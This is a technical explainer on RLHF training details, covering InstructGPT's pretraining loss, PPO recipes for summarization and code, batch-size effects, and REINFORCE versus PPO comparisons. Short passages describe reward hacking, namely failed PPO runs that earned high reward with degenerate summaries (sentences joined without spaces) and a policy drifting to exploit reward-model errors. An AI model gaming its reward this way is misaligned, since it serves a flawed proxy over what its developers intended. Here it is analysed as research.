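$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second, $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$, and $\gamma_{\text{ptx}}$ sets how much that text counts. Leaving out clipping, the gradient is

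$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})\right]$$

The two sums have the same form, but every pretraining token gets the same positive weight where PPO would use an advantage. The gradient still varies between tokens. For a token's own logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), it is the coefficient times one minus the token's probability. If PPO lowers the probability of a passage's next word from 0.9 to 0.2, the gradient rises from 0.1 to 0.8 times the coefficient. The loss therefore acts most strongly on passages that the policy predicts badly.

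The KL penalty also restrains the policy, but only on the responses it samples for the training prompts. If all the prompts are English requests for advice, the policy could lose its ability to translate French without increasing the penalty, because no sampled response involves translation. The pretraining loss would increase in this case if the pretraining corpus contained French text.

The two terms also measure distance in opposite directions. Lambert explains that supervised training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages over a fixed set of texts, while the penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own samples. A supervised loss therefore penalizes a policy much more for dropping something the data contains. If two continuations are equally likely in both the data and the reference model, and the policy chooses one of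 them 99% of the time, the reverse divergence is 0.64 and can never exceed 0.69, however strong the preference becomes. The forward divergence is 1.61 and grows without limit as the other continuation's probability approaches zero.

### The InstructGPT experiments

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, both with the pretraining loss (PPO-ptx) and without it. Each gradient step used 64 sampled responses and, for PPO-ptx, eight times as many passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. For PPO-ptx, they added the PPO and pretraining gradients together before each update. They set the pretraining coefficient to 27.8 and the KL coefficient to 0.02. The value 27.8 is a poor guide for other code, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens.

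The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC are reading comprehension tests, and their F1 score measures word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag the model chooses a plausible ending, in RTE it judges whether a passage supports a conclusion, and in SST it judges whether a text is positive or negative.

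| Benchmark | Original GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (% correct) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

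PPO alone scored 18 points lower than the original model on SQuADv2 and 13 points lower on translation. Adding the pretraining loss (PPO-ptx) recovered all of the SQuADv2 decline and about three quarters of the translation decline. Recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with PPO alone, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2.

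The large declines came on tasks where the model writes out its answer. For HellaSwag, RTE and SST, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed choices, and PPO lost three points on HellaSwag, gained ten on RTE and stayed level on SST. DROP answers are often as short as "25 to 44", so a chat model that replies in a full sentence loses F1 even when it is right. Some of the alignment tax may therefore be a change of style rather than lost knowledge, and training on pretraining text could reverse either one.

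The supervised model in the table trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while the PPO runs started from a different model, trained for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. PPO and PPO-ptx shared that starting point, so the difference between them is mostly due to the pretraining loss. The team tuned the learning rate with and without this loss, which also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller models at a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. A comparison at a single high learning rate would therefore have made PPO-ptx look better than it was.

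The team chose the coefficient by trying a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values also lowered the reward on validation prompts, but human ratings hardly changed. A value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

They then set the pretraining coefficient to zero and raised the KL coefficient instead, to as high as 2.0, 100 times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped significantly. The reference model in this sweep was the original GPT-3, so the penalty pulled the policy toward the model whose abilities they wanted to recover. Using the supervised starting model as the reference gave similar results. This is the best evidence that a larger KL penalty cannot replace the pretraining loss, although it comes from one small model and two benchmarks.

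PPO may not have caused all of the decline at 1.3 billion parameters. On SQuADv2 with solved examples in the prompt, the original GPT-3 model scored 58.9, the supervised baseline 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1. PPO started from a different supervised model, so these scores don't show exactly how much each stage contributed to the decline. But if supervised training had already lowered the score, a penalty for diverging from the supervised model could only prevent further losses. A penalty for diverging from GPT-3 could in principle restore the ability, but only through training on responses to customer prompts. PPO-ptx trained directly on the relevant kind of text and scored 58.3.

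Adding the pretraining loss roughly doubled training time when the team used eight pretraining passages per response. With four passages, the policy's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. With 32, preliminary human ratings were better, but training took several times as long. The loss also protected benchmark scores less well in longer runs. When the team doubled the smallest model's training to 512,000 responses, using three random seeds, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

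Adding a pretraining loss also undoes some of PPO's improvements. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the original 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true and informative answers to 19% of questions. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. At 175 billion parameters the figures were 25%, 75% and 69%, so the larger model lost much less of the improvement. On ordinary customer prompts, adding the loss did not change annotators' preferences much, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts written for the original GPT-3.

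### C-Eval and open implementations

Zheng and colleagues tested the same idea on their Chinese models with C-Eval, an exam of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 subjects and four difficulty levels. They gave the supervised model, PPO-max and PPO-ptx a few solved examples in the prompt. PPO-max scored below the supervised model, and PPO-ptx reduced the decline. Because the questions are multiple choice, wordier answers are less likely to explain the decline here than on SQuADv2.

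The team published the scores as a bar chart and described no repeated runs, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Their human ratings don't compare PPO-max with PPO-ptx, so a developer cannot tell whether recovering the exam performance made the chat responses worse.

Open-source developers made the loss optional. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), which describes a training system built to reproduce the InstructGPT pipeline, calls it "mixture training" and notes that other projects often omitted it. The paper cites InstructGPT as evidence that the loss helps. The extra training time probably discouraged some projects, and a team that starts from someone else's model may not have that model's pretraining data.

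*Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings* (2024) extends InstructGPT's approach from PPO to DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It adds a weighted supervised loss on dialogues from the earlier supervised stage instead of pretraining text, so the loss protects the assistant's trained conversational behaviour more than its general knowledge.

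### Forgetting in later reinforcement learning

Experiments from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning often needs less protection against forgetting than InstructGPT did. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. Lambert's explanation is that many policies can earn a high reward, and training on the policy's own samples favours those close to the starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to these on-policy samples. It measures forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training set.

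InstructGPT showed the opposite pattern. At 175 billion parameters, PPO scored 14 points below the supervised baseline on SQuADv2 and more than 8 points below it on translation. But *RL's Razor* compares models that do about equally well on the new task, whereas annotators clearly preferred InstructGPT's PPO responses to the supervised ones. The kind of reward may also matter. A policy can keep finding ways to raise a reward model's score, but under GRPO with a verifiable reward, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly stops contributing to the update.

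*VerIF* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for instruction following, likewise reports no decline on general benchmarks and gains on some, including the mathematics test GSM8K. However, Phan, Yang and colleagues warn in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) that models can lose basic skills during prolonged training with verifiable rewards if nothing regularizes them. They also argue that a KL penalty does not guarantee protection, because it is computed on the current task. Their method, RECAP, replays data from other domains and adjusts the weight of each training objective during training. It preserved general abilities and improved reasoning in vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

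The text on which the KL penalty is computed may matter as much as the penalty's strength. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method for training language model agents in which the model must also follow auxiliary instructions that it is never trained on. As training continued, the model lost this ability, and the score in every run eventually collapsed to zero. Penalizing divergence from the initial model on those instructions prevented the collapse. The extra training this allowed did not significantly improve final performance, so the researchers had lost little by stopping early.

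A policy can also forget how to solve problems from its training task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracks problems that the policy once solved in every sample and later fails. Its method for retaining them, ReMind, raised average scores on eight image-text benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points over GRPO and 3.4 over DAPO. ReMind also outperformed baselines that replay earlier data, so replay may not be the best remedy for this forgetting.

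The theoretical paper *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that replay, which mixes old data into training, changes the best solution in supervised training but not in reinforcement learning with a reverse KL term. In its model, supervised training on new data alone eventually drives the probability of old behaviour to zero, but if 10% of the data is old, the best solution keeps 10% of its probability on old behaviour. In the reinforcement learning case, replay only helps training on finite batches reach the best solution. PPO-ptx does change the best solution, because it adds a supervised loss with its own weight to the objective.

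It is unclear how many current chat and reasoning models still train with a PPO-ptx loss. Standard GRPO does not include one. *DEEPO* (2026) adds a weighted auxiliary loss to GRPO alongside a KL penalty, but its purpose is to reduce hallucination in image-text models. VAPO, a PPO recipe for long reasoning, adds a next-token loss on the policy's own correct answers. This loss reinforces successful solutions but does not protect unrelated skills. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) instead describes including replay in the fine-tuning data. Its developers started from the open model Nemotron 3 Super and mixed some of its original post-training data with new responses sampled from the unmodified model.

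## Two PPO recipes of 2024 for summarization, dialogue and code

By early 2024 many open-source developers preferred DPO to PPO, because DPO learns directly from preference pairs and needs neither a reward model nor a critic. Two studies from that spring supported PPO by working on its details. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced an OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts and listed every setting that seemed to matter. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) added three techniques to a basic version of PPO and measured the results on dialogue and programming.

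### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization runs

In the original 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models trained on human feedback wrote better summaries. Huang and colleagues chose this task because bad summaries are fairly easy to recognize and runs are quick with short texts. Posts had at most 512 tokens and the human-written summaries at most 53.

The team trained models from the open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each stage. Each PPO run generated a million summaries, going through the 116,722 training posts more than eight times, and took four gradient steps on every batch of 512. The KL coefficient was 0.05 and λ was 0.95.

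The paper lists 25 numbered details, and many of the PPO details come from OpenAI's code. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) had already examined the code that Ziegler and colleagues released in 2019 and rewritten it for current software in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

The reward model learns to score a summary only at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Its outputs at earlier positions are almost always negative and are not meaningful scores, so a summary that reaches the length limit without an EOS token has no valid reward. The "EOS trick" gives such a summary a fixed reward of −1, which also discourages the policy from running on. But the policy must first learn to produce the EOS token. Many programs prevent this because they pad short texts with that token and exclude padding from the supervised loss, which excludes the real EOS tokens too. The model then often keeps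 writing, so the team used a separate padding token.

They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability on each forward pass. The importance ratio then differs from 1 at the first gradient step, before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

| Detail | Setting | Evidence in the study |
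|---|---|---|
| Summary without an end token | Reward of −1 | Documented |
| Dropout | Off | Documented |
| Reward normalization | Shift scores so that human-written summaries average 0 | Documented |
| Reward whitening | Optional: divide token rewards by their standard deviation, keep the mean | Tested with and without |
| Advantage whitening | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Documented |
| Value clipping | Range of 0.2 | Documented |
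| Starting point of the critic | Reward model | Documented |

Reward whitening is the only one of these details that the team added or removed while holding the rest fixed. The recipe works as a whole, so the other details are compatible with good results, but the study doesn't show whether value clipping, for example, is necessary.

### Win rates by model size

GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. Win rates rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

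Two runs of the smallest model went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to join whole sentences without spaces. Both runs earned a higher reward than the successful runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty, so PPO had optimized the objective it was given.

The reward model is a likely cause of the failed seeds. On pairs of summaries, the smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the two larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Because the reward model grew along with the policy, the win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from each. Huang and colleagues' decision to publish the failed seeds is valuable because a single run at this size could have suggested either that the recipe works or that it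 doesn't.

PPO made summaries longer, and its win rate rose with summary length. When the team compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning at every length. Reward whitening seems to have lowered the win rate mainly by shortening the summaries, since at equal length the models did about equally well with and without it.

### When whitening cancels a change in the rewards

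Oddly, dividing rewards by a constant changes how long a summary is. Simple algebra shows which changes to the rewards affect the policy and which cancel out.

Suppose a trainer replaces the score $R$ of every response with $wR + b$, where $w$ is positive. Let $K_t$ be the sum of the KL terms in the reward from token $t$ onward. With a discount factor of 1, the return changes from $G_t = R + K_t$ to

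$$\tilde G_t = wR + b + K_t = w\left(R + \frac{K_t}{w}\right) + b$$

The bracket is the return for the original scores with the KL coefficient divided by $w$. If the trainer also multiplies the coefficient by $w$, the return becomes $wG_t + b$. A critic that has adapted to the new rewards predicts $wV + b$, and at λ = 1 the advantage is

$$\tilde A_t = (wG_t + b) - (wV(s_t) + b) = wA_t$$

Advantage whitening then removes $w$, because it appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation:

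$$\frac{wA_t - \text{mean}(wA)}{\text{std}(wA)} = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}(A)}{\text{std}(A)}$$

The policy gets exactly the same update as before, so a suitable KL coefficient can do the same thing as normalizing the scores. Normalizing does, however, make one coefficient mean the same thing for different reward models. On validation data, the average standard deviation of the scores was 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Rescaling both to 1 and keeping a coefficient of 0.05 would be like using 0.096 and 0.068 on the original scores.

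The argument assumes that the critic has caught up. At λ = 1 a shift $b$ does no harm even before then, since it raises every advantage by the same amount and whitening subtracts the mean. (A change of scale does have to wait for the critic.) At lower λ, a shift that the critic has not learned looks like a surprise at the last token, and a token $k$ positions earlier receives only $\lambda^k b$ of it. Take again the three-token response for which the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and raise the final reward from 1 to 3 without changing the critic. The whitened advantages are:

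| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, reward 1 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| λ = 1, reward 3 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| λ = 0.5, reward 1 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| λ = 0.5, reward 3 | −1.12 | −0.20 | 1.31 |

With λ = 0.5, the last token goes from having the lowest advantage to having the highest. The advantages return to their original values once the critic's predictions have risen by 2. A single shift therefore causes only a temporary distortion, but a trainer that computes a new mean and standard deviation for every batch keeps moving the critic's target, and moves it more when batches are small.

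Reward whitening, the optional step in the N+ study, breaks the equivalence in a way that no critic can repair. It applies to the reward of each token, so with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The second term is a constant added to every token's reward, so a longer response receives it more times. The critic can learn how many tokens usually remain, but the actual number depends on what the policy writes, so the policy can raise its return by changing the length of its responses. For example, suppose all summaries in a batch have 30 tokens and a score of 4.5, with no KL penalty or padding. The mean token reward is then 0.15, the standard deviation is 0.81, and the constant is about −0.036. Each extra token slightly lowers the return, which would push the policy toward shorter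 summaries. This agrees with what the team observed, although they did not test this explanation. The constant becomes positive if the standard deviation exceeds 1 while the mean stays positive.

Other parts of a recipe also depend on the scale or zero point of the rewards. One is the fixed reward for unfinished summaries. In an example from the paper, a properly finished summary from a supervised model scored −3.4, so an unfinished one with a reward of −1 would have received the higher reward. Value clipping also depends on the scale, because its range of 0.2 is in the units of the reward. If all rewards triple, the critic's predictions have to move three times as far, but the clipping range stays the same. Clipping the rewards, as PPO-max does, is not a linear change, so the algebra doesn't apply to it.

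### Three additions for dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues tested PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data and on two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. They started with a baseline and added advantage normalization, then a larger batch, then a reference model updated as a moving average of the policy. They set λ to 1 and normalized the critic's targets.

Batch size mattered far more for code than for dialogue. In the team's conference slides, the average dialogue reward was between 0.70 and 0.72 for the baseline, with normalization added, and with the larger batch added as well. On APPS, increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 raised the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts by about 10%.

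Advantage normalization probably helps on code because success is rare. Suppose 5% of programs pass, a passing program earns 1 and a failing one 0, and the critic correctly predicts 0.05 throughout. The advantages are 0.95 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so normalization scales them to 4.4 and −0.23. A rare success then produces a large update, but so does a program that passed by luck or because a test accepted a wrong answer.

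A batch of 64 programs may also be too small when successes are rare. If 1% of programs pass, 53% of such batches contain no passing program, and the policy learns only from failures. With batches of 512, that share falls to 0.6%. A dialogue reward model gives every response a graded score, so even a small batch shows which responses are better. Using eight times as many responses reduces noise there too, by a factor of about 2.8, but this may help little.

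The third technique changes what the KL penalty restrains. After each update, the trainer moves the reference weights slightly toward the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.99 and the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference model trails it by about 100 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes but no longer limits how far it can move from the starting model. This is attractive when the best policy is far from the starting model, and relatively safe when program tests supply the reward. It is riskier with a learned reward model, because if the policy slowly drifts into exploiting the reward model's errors, the reference model drifts with it and the penalty stays small.

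Adding the techniques one at a time leaves several of these questions open. The ablation covers only four of the eight possible combinations of the three techniques. Xu and colleagues measured normalization at the small batch size, where the mean and standard deviation are noisy. Enlarging the batch then improved both the gradient and the normalization, but the whole gain appears under "large batch". They added the moving reference last, so the ablation shows its effect on a PPO that was already working well. It may help less, or do harm, in an unstable run.

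With a batch eight times larger, the policy also trains on eight times as many responses if the number of updates stays the same, or gets an eighth as many batches if the number of responses does. The best learning rate may shift too. Using a larger batch is good advice for someone training a code model with PPO, but the result doesn't isolate reduced gradient noise as the reason it helps.

### Batch size in the Tülu 2 runs

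In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (June 2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a slightly different effect of batch size. They trained Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points over their benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Most of the study compares datasets, reward models and prompts, and the PPO settings come largely from pilot runs.

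Their recipe is simpler than the N+ recipe. They whitened the advantages but neither normalized nor whitened the rewards, and they found PPO quite robust to reward models with different output ranges, as the algebra implies if the KL coefficient is about right. They lowered the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 for a reward model with 70 billion parameters, explaining that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Since they left the scores unnormalized, a narrower spread of scores from that model could also be a reason to lower the coefficient. For a response cut off at the length limit, they set the reward to a large negative number such as −10, which avoids the problem with −1.

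In pilot runs, several passes over the same responses destabilized training, so Ivison and colleagues took one gradient step on each batch of 64. They list a clipping range of 0.2 for both the policy and the critic, but neither clip takes effect with only one step per batch, so clipping did not contribute to PPO's lead over DPO in this study.

The only controlled test of PPO settings was about speed. Generating responses took more than 95% of the training time, and larger batches of prompts make generation more efficient. The team kept the number of gradient steps fixed.

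| Prompts per batch | Responses per prompt | Responses per gradient step | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 128 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

The first attempt with 512 prompts was severely unstable. Like most PPO implementations, it computed the old probabilities and the critic's predictions once for the whole batch, so both were out of date by the later steps. The team traced the instability to the critic, whose loss fell too slowly to give reliable advantages, and fixed it by recomputing both quantities before each step. This keeps the critic's predictions current, but it also sets every importance ratio to 1, so the update no longer corrects for the responses having been generated by an older policy.

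Ivison and colleagues concluded that fully fresh responses are worth the extra time, but the scores are weak evidence for that. The score was 0.6 points lower with the bigger batch, and two results for the same setup differ by almost as much. The setup in the first row scored 62.2 in the study's main comparison and 61.7 here.

The contrast with Xu and colleagues is largely due to the definition of "batch size", which can mean the number of responses generated between updates or the number used in one gradient step. Xu and colleagues split their batch of 512 responses into four minibatches of 128. In the second row of the table, each gradient step still used only 64 responses, so the bigger batch made the responses older without making the gradient less noisy. Reports of an ablation should therefore state which number changed. The reward also differed, because a learned reward model scored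 every Tülu response and rare successes were not a problem.

### The recipes in open-source libraries

Advantage whitening was already standard by then. Ivison and colleagues compared their program with four other open implementations, and all five whitened advantages. Four of the five whitened rewards, three normalized rewards, and only their own program used the EOS trick.

The N+ recipe had a direct route into widely used software because Huang and his co-author Lewis Tunstall also worked on TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Researchers kept using the recipe as a baseline. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) refers readers to the N+ work for the details of PPO and takes its settings from TRL's defaults. It trains Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on the same Reddit task and on Anthropic's dialogues. Its new method optimized the objective about as well as PPO, and a language model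 acting as judge preferred its responses to PPO's. Two of the N+ runs had collapsed at this model size, so the comparison may not carry over to larger models.

Swift's default KL coefficient and value clipping range match those of the N+ study, but the Tülu runs used the same values, so the match does not prove that Swift took them from either recipe. Taking a single gradient step per batch did not become standard even in the Tülu series, since Tülu 3 made several passes over each batch for its smaller models.

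## Replacing PPO with REINFORCE in preference training

The studies so far kept PPO and looked for settings that made it work. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere questioned whether it was the right algorithm. In *Back to Basics*, published in February 2024, they removed parts of PPO until only REINFORCE was left, and reported that the simpler algorithm trained better summarization and chat models.

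### The strong-initialization argument

Bootstrapping and clipping guard against noisy or oversized updates. Such updates are a serious problem when training a robot controller that starts with random behaviour. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for text, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, but Ahmadian and colleagues pointed out that those experiments started from random or weak models.

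A fine-tuned model gives most of its probability to a few tokens. In a Llama dialogue model with a vocabulary of 32,000, the team found that after the first token of a response, the most likely token at each step had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%. The team concluded that large, high-variance updates are unlikely in this setting, so reducing variance further is not worth the added bias.

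They also treated the whole response as a single action, arguing that the reward model scores only complete responses and that adding a given token to a text always has the same result, whereas a robot's movement may not. This predictability removes only one source of randomness, since the final reward still depends on which later tokens the policy samples.

A short calculation shows how much concentrated probabilities reduce the noise. If $p$ is the vector of token probabilities and $e_o$ is a vector with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_o - p$. Its average squared length is

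$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}\,\|e_o - p\|^2 = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

The noise per token is one minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. It is almost exactly 1 for an even choice among 32,000 tokens and 0.9 for an even choice among ten, so vocabulary size hardly matters. The sum of squares lies between the square of the top token's probability and that probability itself, so if the top token averages 60%, the noise is between 0.4 and 0.64. Concentrating probability on fewer tokens therefore lowers the noise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, which is probably too little to explain why REINFORCE would fail from a random start and succeed from a pretrained one.

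The rewards are a more likely explanation. A random policy almost never writes a readable sentence, so all its samples score about equally badly, while a fine-tuned model's samples include clearly better and worse answers. Strong initialization would then matter mainly because it makes the samples informative. The squared gradients also add up over a response's tokens, so a 1,000-token response has about 20 times the noise of a 50-token one, and a result from short chats may not hold for long ones.

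Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give a different reason why a concentrated policy should help. In a transformer, attention connects each position to all earlier ones, so the gradient at a late token also flows back into the model's internal states at earlier tokens. They argue that this carries some of the information a critic would supply. The gradient cannot flow through the sampling of a token, and they bound the part that is lost at each step by

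$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}}$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that step, $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary and $C$ a constant. The fraction under the root is the same normalized entropy that Ahmadian's team plotted for their Llama model. Because of the square root, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the bound by only 68%. The derivation also replaces discrete tokens with a continuous approximation, and it does not compare the signal in the gradient with what a good critic would add.

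### Tests of λ, clipping and per-token credit

*Back to Basics* uses two datasets, OpenAI's Reddit summarization task (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH). It trains Pythia 6.9B on both and Llama 7B on HH. Every algorithm takes two gradient steps per batch.

"Back to Basics" tests whether lower variance is worth some bias by training the Llama model with PPO at λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction. This fits the paper's argument, but an inaccurate critic would produce the same pattern. The published training curves cover only one model and one dataset, and they can't separate these explanations.

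Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference to the reward. The team removed it from the policy and critic losses at the same time, so the test would miss opposite effects that cancelled out. When clipping was on, it took effect less than 5% of the time on average, which the team interpreted as a sign that the policy changed slowly. But they took only two steps per batch, and clipping could act only on the second, so the result may not apply to training runs that take many steps per batch.

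With λ set to 1, the team then removed the importance ratio as well, and reward stayed the same or rose slightly. They called this version vanilla policy gradient. It still uses a critic to provide the baseline for each token, so its success is evidence that bootstrapping and clipping are unnecessary, but not that the critic is.

The last step was to replace per-token credit with a single advantage for the whole response. At λ = 1, this mainly changes the baseline. REINFORCE still updates every token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Without the KL penalty, it weights each token's gradient by $R - b$, where $R$ is the final reward and $b$ is the baseline, while vanilla policy gradient uses $R - V(s_t)$. The KL penalty adds a small difference, because REINFORCE also includes penalties on earlier tokens in each token's weight, which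 adds noise but no bias. In the Cohere experiments, $b$ was the running average of all rewards seen in training, so it did not depend on the prompt.

REINFORCE nevertheless earned higher rewards than vanilla policy gradient, and the team concluded that there is no need to model partial responses. But vanilla policy gradient used a trained critic as its baseline, while REINFORCE used a single running average. A critic that had learned which prompts tend to earn high rewards should have been the better baseline, so the result suggests that this one had learned little of use.

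### Win rates and the PPO baseline

GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the preferred responses in the HH data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won and the average length, in tokens, of the Llama model's answers. RAFT generates several responses per prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one.

| Method | Responses per prompt | TL;DR | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) | Length, HH (Llama) |
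|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| DPO | Uses existing pairs | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

The paper's text gives the advantage over PPO as 3.2 to 20.3 points. The upper figure matches vanilla policy gradient's lead on HH (Llama), but that method's smallest lead in the table is 2.8 points, on TL;DR. REINFORCE with a baseline leads PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points.

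The smaller differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates near 70% has a standard error of about two points, and variation between training runs adds to that. The 2.8-point lead is therefore weak evidence, and so is REINFORCE's lead of 0.3 to 3 points over vanilla policy gradient. PPO's deficits on the dialogue data are much too large to be due to chance.

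The Llama model trained with PPO also gave very short answers. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it replied in one sentence that overstretching can cause soreness or injury. The RLOO model gave the same causes and added advice on stretching gradually. The judge had to choose the more helpful response, so answering in one sentence could by itself lose many comparisons.

An inaccurate critic can lead a policy to end its responses early. Suppose the critic predicts 0 at every position, every complete response scores 2, and λ is 0.95. If the policy ends its response at some point, the end-of-sequence token gets an advantage of 2. If it continues for another 20 tokens, the token it chose instead gets only 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72, so training favours stopping. At λ = 1 both tokens get 2, and training no longer favours stopping. Answers were more than twice as long under vanilla policy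 gradient, which uses λ = 1, as under PPO, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason or list the λ of the PPO runs in the table.

Comparisons with other methods also suggest that the PPO baseline was weak. DPO beat PPO by almost 30 points on HH (Llama), whereas PPO slightly outperformed DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a co-author of that study wrote that the differences between algorithm variants are normally smaller than those between popular preference datasets. RAFT, which has no critic and does not train on its worse responses, also beat PPO on every task. On TL;DR, Huang and colleagues reached nearly 80% with tuned PPO on a Pythia model of the same size, although they used a different judge, GPT-3.5.

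The team did limited tuning. They tried two learning rates for PPO and vanilla policy gradient and three for RLOO and RAFT, then used the lowest, 10⁻⁶, for all four methods. They mention no separate learning rate for the critic and no period of training the critic alone, which Zheng and colleagues had found helpful. The large gaps on the dialogue data are good evidence that PPO fails badly when its critic is poor and that REINFORCE avoids this failure, but much weaker evidence that a well-tuned PPO is worse than REINFORCE.

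### RLOO, ReMax and the choice of baseline

RLOO gave the best results on all three tasks. With two responses per prompt, its update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, each weighted by half the difference in reward. DPO also contrasts two responses, but it takes them from a fixed dataset.

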